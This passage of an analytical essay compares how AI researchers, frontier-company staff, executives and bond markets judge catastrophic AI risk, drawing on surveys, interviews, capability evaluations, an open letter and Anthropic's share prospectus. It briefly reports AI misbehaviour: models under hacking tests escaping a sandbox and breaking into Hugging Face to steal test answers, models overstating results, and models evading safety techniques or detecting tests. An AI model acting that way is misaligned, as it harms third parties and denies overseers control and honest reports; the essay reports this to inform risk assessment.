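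Surveyors also choose whom to recruit. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there might well be more concerned about discrimination than extinction, but adding a few hundred of them to the sample would probably not move the median far.

Some critics think nobody should ask for these numbers. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part because, in his view, the questions invite "baseless speculation" about extinction without describing how it would happen. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and would rather fund careful analysis of it.

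Grace agrees that the forecasts aren't very reliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. That is convincing, since it requires only that many researchers take the danger seriously, not that their figures are accurate. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes it down. That is also true, but it doesn't show that researchers who publish conference papers are the best people to ask.

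### A vote share reported as a probability

Researchers can misdescribe what they asked even when they choose their panel well. In the first report from LEAP, its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. After critics pointed this out on an online forum in November 2025, the institute corrected the report. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

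The two statements can differ widely. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and 77% will choose "slow". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that every panelist will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that none will. Both answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that "rapid" will win the vote. Panelists also have to choose the closest scenario even if none fits well, so "rapid" could win even if AI can't do everything that scenario describes.

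The correction doesn't change LEAP's estimates of catastrophe, because the experts gave those probabilities directly. But it does mean that multiplying 23% by the panel's estimate of catastrophe under rapid progress would be a mistake, because 23% doesn't measure the chance of rapid progress.

### Asking about 24 risks

AI Impacts asked about one extreme outcome, while the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland asked experts to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that 272 experts in 37 countries gave in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

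For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new protections, and once assuming they add "pragmatic" ones. Everyone also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The table shows the results for three risks that scored high on both measures.

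| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new protections | With pragmatic protections | Chosen as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by expected severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered each question. All the experts chose their top concerns, but they judged severity only for risks in their own field, and people who study a danger may be especially worried about it.

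The probabilities are far higher than LEAP's, mainly because a million deaths, or a large enough financial or political disaster, counted as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting studies with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Their figures are also means rather than medians. Giving people five boxes to fill may also lead them to assign some probability to each, even when they think the worst outcome has almost no chance of happening.

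It would also be a mistake to combine the risks as if they were independent, because they overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI's help, for example, could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The experts never estimated the overall chance.

Recruitment probably pushed the figures up too. Most ways of qualifying for the panel required work on AI governance or risk, whereas AI Impacts invited anyone with a recent paper at selected venues. Of the 826 people the MIT team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. The other respondents volunteered or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than other experts. The Commonwealth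 Bank of Australia, which funded the study and reviewed its design, is a less likely source of bias because it has no obvious interest in alarming results.

The main results pool experts from universities, industry, government and civil society, so they don't show whether workplace made a difference. The three rounds could help answer that. If experts from different workplaces disagreed at first and moved closer after reading each other's reasons, they had probably been missing some of each other's arguments, though they might also have moved closer to fit in.

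## Why do researchers at frontier companies and universities disagree?

Surveys that treat industry as one group have found little difference between companies and universities on catastrophic risk. A set of interviews that separated the frontier companies from the rest of industry did find a divide over how soon AI will be able to do AI research by itself, and how fast AI would improve after that.

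AI companies already use their own models for part of their AI research. AI agents write and run code and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Better AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce better AI. Researchers call this loop "recursive self-improvement" if it runs without people. An "intelligence explosion" is a very fast version, in which each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly than the last. People who expect an explosion have a reason to rate catastrophic risk higher, because there would be less time to find and fix dangerous faults.

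### Twenty-five interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops at two leading AI conferences, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

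Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least four of the nine academics must have been among them, since only 16 participants worked outside universities. The most common fears were that automation would amplify every other danger from AI (18 interviews) and that regulation and human understanding would fall behind (17 interviews).

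The two groups disagreed more about how hard automation will be. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to it, with models getting steadily better at coding and then at research. The academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while a PhD student doubted that current models could come up with a groundbreaking idea.

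Academics were also more skeptical of explosive growth. Technical doubts about it came up in 16 interviews, at least seven of them with people outside universities. One frontier researcher expected gradual progress and thought it had already begun. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

These results are a weak guide to AI researchers in general. The sample was not random, and people who write papers about self-improving AI probably take the idea more seriously than most academics do, which would make the divide look smaller than it is. Recruiting through contacts could have made it look larger, because many of those contacts came from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that also funded the study, and the company researchers may therefore have been unusually worried. The groups were also small, and five of the nine academics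 were PhD students. If six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

The analysis has weaknesses too. Field developed the themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into categories for the charts. The sample prompt included each person's type of employer as well as the transcript. This could have biased the sorting, for example if Claude classified a company researcher's ambiguous answer as confidence about progress because of where that person worked. Leaving the employer out of the prompt would have prevented this.

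The interviewers also did not ask for a probability of catastrophe. An academic may think that automated research would be extremely dangerous but is decades away.

### How the participants explained the divide

Participants offered six explanations. Some concern what each group knows, and others concern where its members work.

| Explanation | Who gave it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| People at the companies have watched AI improve quickly | a former company researcher | evidence |
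| Company leaders encourage staff to talk about self-improving AI | two company researchers | mostly position |
| Academics earn respect by criticizing | a professor | mostly position |
| Academics fear looking like cranks | a PhD student | position |
| Believers leave universities to join the companies | company researchers | selection |
| Investors reward bold claims | the more skeptical participants | position |

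The former company researcher said that people inside the companies remember the objections of two and four years earlier, and that "they just turned out to be false". A year later, Alex Cloud of Anthropic gave an example in a public comment. Within a year, Cloud had gone from writing code with some help from Claude to writing none, and was instead giving Claude high-level instructions to run experiments.

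Company researchers' experience of recent progress is good evidence about what AI can do, but weaker evidence about what happens next, since the remaining obstacles may be harder than the earlier ones. Academics can point to decades in which AI researchers promised too much. Both groups are extrapolating from the past, but academics are drawing on a much longer period than company researchers, who are looking at the last few years.

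Much of the companies' evidence is also public. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has access to its unreleased work, but in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) he says he expects automated AI research mainly because of published papers and released products. He concludes from these that the pieces are in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. An academic could read the same papers, so private information can't fully explain the divide. It may still contribute, since someone who sees unpublished results at work can't easily ignore them when reading the published ones.

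Everyone interviewed at a frontier company said people regularly discussed self-improving AI at work. Such discussions help people learn the arguments, including the objections. But participants said their colleagues mostly shared their views, and people who keep hearing their own opinion from others can become surer of it without learning anything new.

One company researcher thought academics couldn't raise the subject without risking their funding. That was an outsider's impression, but the academics partly agreed. A professor called skepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticize seem uninformed. This habit protects universities from hype and has a basis in AI's past failures, but it also makes academics slow to accept surprising claims that are true.

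Another academic said that anyone who brings up the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Fear of ridicule mainly affects what people say, so academics may be less skeptical in private than in public. In the long run, it could also affect their beliefs, because people are less likely to read about a subject they can't discuss with colleagues.

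If believers leave universities for the companies, the disagreement exists before they see any company's private results. The four former company researchers had mixed views on how clear the path is, but four is too few to show whether people change their minds after leaving.

Investors want to hear that progress will be fast, but not that the product may be deadly. Automated AI research is both a selling point and a danger, so a company that exaggerates how close it is to automating research will also make the danger look closer. A startup founder in the study argued that researchers may think mainly about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), while their employers "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

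The gap in evidence could widen. Of the 20 participants with a clear answer, half expected that once models can do AI research, companies will keep them for internal use, and only four expected companies to release them to the public. If companies do keep them internal, academics would be judging the technology from weaker models than company researchers use.

### Newer evidence

Both sides now have better evidence than they did when Field and colleagues interviewed them. The strongest evidence for fast progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people would take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,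 2026) reports that the time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

This agrees well with a forecast from the interviews. One company researcher assumed that the time horizon would double every four months, and guessed that 40-hour tasks were five doublings away. That would take 20 months, from August 2025 to April 2027. Going from 27 hours to 40 takes a little over half a doubling, or about two months at the current rate, so models could reach 40 hours in early 2027. METR has changed its tasks since the interviews, so the comparison is rough.

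METR also studied AI's effect on research inside Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that competitors wouldn't see it. Insiders therefore know things that academics don't. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are very uncertain how to read it. Access to private evidence has made them better informed but left them unsure,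 as MacKenzie also found among missile engineers.

The best evidence for doubt concerns whether models can come up with new ideas. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, and the models in the main test had never seen that method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Another leading model achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

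The comparison sets a high bar for the models because the human method was a published success, and it involves only one method. Most ideas that human researchers try also fail, so a typical researcher given the same task and budget might not have done much better. Still, the models fell short on the kind of work that an intelligence explosion would need. The PhD student who doubted that current models could have groundbreaking ideas had said that AI inventing a new training method would be a concrete milestone, and expected AI to reach this sort of milestone within a year or two.

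METR found similar evidence when its researchers asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models through trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research idea is promising.

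The results from METR and Epoch AI are therefore compatible. In 15 of the interviews, participants had already distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part. The main disagreement now is over how well the fast progress on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that require judgment. If it carries over well, the company researchers are probably right about the path. If not, people will remain the bottleneck, though an AI that only carries out experiments could still speed up research a great deal.

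Skeptics have also cited a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which about three-quarters thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now a poor guide to expert opinion, because when the association published it, the longest tasks that models could usually complete took a person about an hour.

### AI as a normal technology

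Some researchers accept that AI is improving fast but expect it to change society gradually. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganize their buildings and the way people worked. They expect organizations to need many years to adapt to AI too, which would give people time to notice problems and respond.

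In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume this would end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They call society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected defense against AI risks.

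This position is stronger than doubting the benchmarks, because another jump in time horizons would not refute it. It is weakest where AI can have large effects without wide adoption. AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not slow the use of AI to develop better AI.

A security incident in July 2026 illustrates both points. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, in a closed environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. The models harmed Hugging Face even though it had not adopted them. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days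 before OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests. This is the kind of resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend, although a more capable model might have been harder to stop.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

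akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list of signers saved on the first day, counted 1,134 names, of which 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They include Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

The statement shows that many people at these companies, including some of the most senior, think AI could soon automate AI research, but it shows much less about how likely they think a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the statement and points out that its careful wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. The signers' comments reflect different views. An OpenAI researcher wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", whereas an Anthropic employee did not think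 the current pace was dangerous yet, and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. The signers also include recruiters and sales staff, who have no special knowledge of how models behave.

Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI to cause extinction, criticized the statement for playing down the danger. It opens with the claim that AI could create "a dramatically better future", but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers describing a bridge that might collapse as one that could dramatically improve people's commutes.

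### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed the July statement. In September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and used much stronger language, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied with his estimate of over 10% and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, gave no figure but wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

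Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical researcher gave a 10% chance of a disaster caused by losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more pessimistic, because the survey question had no ten-year deadline and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Later that month, Amodei, who leads the company, published an essay urging companies to slow the pace of frontier development, and other major developers backed the call (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

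### Are the warnings marketing?

Skeptics suspect that companies talk about the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). The September warnings gave skeptics a reason for suspicion, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could have approached $2 trillion. One way to test the suspicion is to look at what people lost by giving the warnings.

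Coxon made the largest financial sacrifice when he gave up his Anthropic shares. He kept his OpenAI shares but criticized OpenAI at least as harshly, writing that its staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere but no evidence that he is right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that his concern was about the future.

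Hubinger kept his job, and it is unclear whether his post helped or hurt Anthropic. Axios reports that people widely saw it as either a terrible communications mistake or calculated "fear marketing". Marketing is a poor explanation for what he wrote. A company might say its next model will be dangerous in order to seem powerful, but it would hardly want a senior safety researcher to say that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence, especially when it sells itself as the careful company.

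Most signers of "Pacing the Frontier" took little risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so few of their employees were likely to get in trouble for signing it. Yet almost a quarter of the signers on the first day were anonymous, which suggests that some people did expect trouble, whether from their employer, colleagues or strangers online.

Executives have more to gain from a slowdown. A rule that slowed every company equally would protect the leading ones and could save them a great deal of money. Executives can also call for restraint while continuing to compete. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training its own models after the July incident. A pause is expensive, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a statement. But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August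 28.

Marketing is thus a poor explanation for Coxon's claims, though a possible one for some executives' claims. Checking the claims independently is more useful than guessing at motives. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. The statement was both a warning and a boast, and METR's estimate of a twofold speedup suggests that it was roughly true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

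No outsider has checked Hubinger's 10% in a similar way, and it is hard to see how one could, because the figure depends on much more than how fast models improve.

### "Industry" is too broad

Field and colleagues separated frontier companies from the rest of industry, which let them see a divide that a single "industry" category could have hidden. Their industry participants outside frontier companies were two researchers at large technology companies and the startup founder. Among these three and the two nonprofit researchers, those with a clear view of the path to automated research mostly expected major obstacles, which put them closer to the skeptical academics than to the frontier researchers.

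Frontier companies also differ from one another. Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, used LinkedIn staff numbers to roughly estimate the share of each company's staff who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the evening of the first day.

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

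Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. xAI, also a frontier company, was missing from the list. All of these companies have unpublished results from advanced models, so access alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put more weight on safety, and it probably attracts people who already share that concern. Its chief executive also signed, which may have encouraged others. The organizers may also have had more contacts at Anthropic.

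Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because their rivals would be less responsible. If he is right, the two companies' employees could give quite different estimates of catastrophic risk while doing much the same work.

Researchers' views may also depend on their country. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and "just want to use AI to make some money", and that people there doubt an intelligence explosion is possible. Participants familiar with research in Germany and Britain described similar skepticism. These are impressions from a handful of people, and Field and colleagues call the international comparison speculative. If the impressions are accurate, differences between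 Silicon Valley and the rest of the world account for part of the apparent divide between companies and universities.

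## How do executives, economists, investors and insurers judge the risk?

Executives buy AI systems, investors and insurers risk money on claims about them, and most people in these groups learn how the systems behave from summaries. They are the closest equivalent to the officers whose war plans relied on missiles, so the certainty trough predicts that they will be more confident than researchers that AI is safe. Economists fit this comparison less well because many of them study AI's effects without depending on it.

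The questions in polls of business leaders have been too simple to test that prediction directly. Bond prices, share prospectuses and insurance offer a different kind of evidence, because the people behind them can lose money or end up in court if they misjudge a risk.

### The chief executives' poll

In June 2023, 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, answered a poll by the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld at a virtual summit. Egan reported in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 42% said AI has the potential to destroy humanity in five to ten years. The table shows the breakdown from Fortune (2023) and adds approximate numbers of people.

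| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI could destroy humanity in as little as five years | 8% | 10 |
| AI could destroy humanity within a decade | 34% | 40 |
| This could never happen, and "not worried" | 58% | 69 |

The 42% agreed that AI has the potential to cause extinction, but they may not have thought it likely. An executive who put the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully have agreed. The AI Impacts survey, four months later, asked researchers for probabilities, so the two results don't show whether executives or researchers were more worried.

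The other 58% fit the trough better, because saying that the danger could never happen expresses complete certainty. But the three shares add up to 100%, so nobody is recorded as expecting the danger to come later than ten years or as answering "don't know". If the poll didn't offer those answers, unsure executives had to choose one that sounded sure.

The sample is also weak. Sonnenfeld invited the audience, and about 200 chief executives attended according to Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), so some 80 of them did not answer. AI was getting heavy news coverage at the time, and Sonnenfeld's team counted more than 200 Wall Street Journal headlines about it in a single month. Sonnenfeld seems to have been ambivalent about the results. He called them "pretty dark and alarming" to CNN, then about a week later wrote with Tian about "paralyzing societal alarmism". The poll is good evidence that chief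 executives disagreed in 2023, but it can't show what they think now.

### Two years or ten

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, conducted a newer and larger survey for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. More than 1,300 leaders and experts, not all of them in business, estimated "the likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

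The item covers far more than catastrophe. The World Economic Forum's discussion of it includes effects on labor markets, societies and global security, so a respondent who expected mass unemployment and nothing worse could have rated it very severe. The question also asked how severe the risk was, not how likely. Its fifth-place ranking is therefore not evidence that these leaders have a high p(doom).

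The jump from 30th over two years to fifth over ten is more informative. The same people rated the same risk for both periods, so differences in knowledge, employer or temperament can't explain the change. Business leaders would therefore look relaxed about AI in a poll about the next two years and worried in a poll about the next ten.

The Forum also asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and 4% of respondents chose AI, putting it eighth. AI ranks higher here than in the two-year ranking, where it is 30th, because the one-year ranking counts people's first choices, while the two-year ranking averages everyone's ratings. About 50 of the 1,300 respondents were enough to put AI eighth, but so few people hardly affect an average.

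### What interest rates can reveal

Investors who buy long-term bonds are betting on the distant future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that bond prices should therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world or end it.

The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Suppose a saver will normally lend $100 in return for $103 of purchasing power a year later. If she comes to believe there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by then, she has only a 90% chance of being able to use the money, so she will ask for about $114 (103 ÷ 0.9).

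Explosive growth has the same effect for a different reason. Someone who expects to be much richer next year has little reason to go without things today, and may prefer to borrow. Either belief, if enough people hold it, leaves fewer lenders and more borrowers, so real rates rise. Economists often write this as a sum:

real rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (growth × sensitivity)

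Impatience is how much people prefer having things now, and sensitivity is how quickly extra income loses its value as a person gets richer. With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk, growth of 2% and a sensitivity of 1, the real rate is 3%. If people expect 10% growth instead, the rate rises to 11%. If they expect 2% growth but also a 2% chance of extinction each year, it rises to 5%.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would.

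An expected growth explosion would show up in interest rates much more clearly than a p(doom) of the size most experts give. The table converts three estimates into yearly risks by spreading each one evenly over its period. It treats the catastrophe in the LEAP survey, the death of more than a tenth of humanity, as if it killed everyone, which exaggerates its effect.

| Belief | Chance per year | Added to the real rate |
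|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert: 5% by 2100 | 0.07% | less than 0.1 points |
| Hubinger: 10% within ten years | 1% | about 1 point |
| Yampolskiy: 99.9% within a hundred years | 6.7% | about 7 points |

If every investor in the world agreed with Hubinger, ten-year real rates would be only about one percentage point higher. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can move rates that much. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't share Yampolskiy's view, but almost no evidence about whether they accept a figure of 5%.

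An expected growth explosion should be much easier to detect in interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households whose wealth when the technology arrives determines how much automated labor they control afterwards. In the model, this expectation raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it.

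Critics' most serious reply is that nobody can make money by correcting a market that misprices the risk of extinction. If a share is too cheap, one rich fund can buy it until the price is right. An investor who expects everyone to die can only spend more, and one person's spending doesn't move world interest rates. Tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save. But an investor who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors come to agree with her, though that may take years.

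Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI gives people more of what they already have, they have less reason to save. If it creates things nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, they may save more to afford them.

A real rate of 3% is also compatible with many combinations of beliefs about AI. Investors might see some chance of a growth explosion and some chance of long stagnation, and the effects on rates would partly cancel out. People who are unsure how AI will affect their incomes may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates.

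### Bond prices when new models come out

Many things besides AI affect the level of interest rates, so the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how U.S. government bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release persuades investors that AI is advancing faster than they thought, long-term yields should rise. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that yields fell, typically by more than ten basis points, or 0.1 percentage points. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, a December 2025 paper, describes the average effects as "robust, and downward".

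Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) offers two readings, which could both be true. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth, or they may now think that extreme outcomes, whether extinction or unlimited abundance, are less likely than they had thought.

Neither reading seems able to explain the whole fall in yields. The study covered 17 releases. If each had permanently lowered the 30-year yield by 0.1 percentage points, the total fall would be 1.7 points. If beliefs about extinction alone caused that fall, investors would have had to start with at least a 40% chance of extinction within 30 years and then dismiss the possibility. If growth expectations alone caused it, and yields moved one-for-one with expected growth, investors would have had to give up almost all of an expected 2% a year. Yields stayed lower for weeks, but much of the fall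 was probably temporary or had other causes.

The economists Howard Kung and James Paron, who contributed to *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields necessarily reflect pessimism about AI. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI may lower yields by leading people to save more as a precaution and to expect healthier government finances. Andrews and Farboodi found no sign that greater uncertainty was driving their results, which counts against the precautionary saving explanation. PIMCO also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that AI may be good for bonds.

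Even a clear reading from the bond market would show how high investors think the risk is, but not how sure they are. The price can be the same whether all buyers put the risk at 5% or half put it at zero and half at 10%.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company must describe its risks before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 and amended on November 2. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people hold this concern even "within our organization".

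Before the filing, journalists had wondered how lawyers would handle the subject. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor". The lawyers attached conditions to the risk. In the fuller wording, quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, the danger arises particularly if people misuse or weaponize the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

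*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length is a poor measure of danger, though, because the second-longest section in the comparison, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that poses no existential threat.

SpaceX owns xAI and so also develops frontier models. Its filing covers all its risks, including those from rockets, in about 38 pages, while Anthropic's takes 93. Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern times to go to "such existential extremes" in a filing. The two companies have comparable technology and the same legal duties, but they described the danger to investors very differently. Their executives may hold different beliefs, or Anthropic may want to look careful. Ortutay notes that it courts business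 customers by stressing safety.

Shareholders can sue a company if its prospectus omits a serious danger, but they have little basis for suing if it mentions one that never materializes. The warning is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought catastrophe too plausible to omit, but weak evidence that anyone there thinks it likely, since a company only has to describe a risk, not estimate its probability. The threat of lawsuits also matters little for extinction itself, because no shareholders would survive to sue.

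Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats aligning AI as a mostly routine problem, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". They judge the filing by different standards. It is candid for a prospectus but much milder than Hubinger's public warning. It also contains few surprises for anyone who follows the company.

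Anthropic's smaller admissions matter more for the certainty trough than its warning about existential risks to humanity. The company told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". In a draft that Reuters reviewed, it added that models may notice when researchers are testing them, which limits how much the tests can show, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The law required Anthropic to disclose these doubts to investors, whereas the similar doubts of MacKenzie's missile engineers were lost before their figures reached the planners.

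Investors may not absorb the disclosed risks. The risk section takes more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute, and many investors will rely on a summary. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

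Investors could believe everything in the filing and still ignore extinction when they decide what to buy. Extinction would make every company's shares worthless, so the risk gives them no reason to prefer another company to Anthropic. Their choice depends on whether Anthropic will do better or worse than other investments if people survive. A note by the financial data firm PitchBook (2026), written before the filing, accordingly scored the company on matters such as its dependence on suppliers and who would control it. Analysts who leave extinction out of such a note may think it impossible, or may see that it doesn't help their clients choose.

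### What insurers can price

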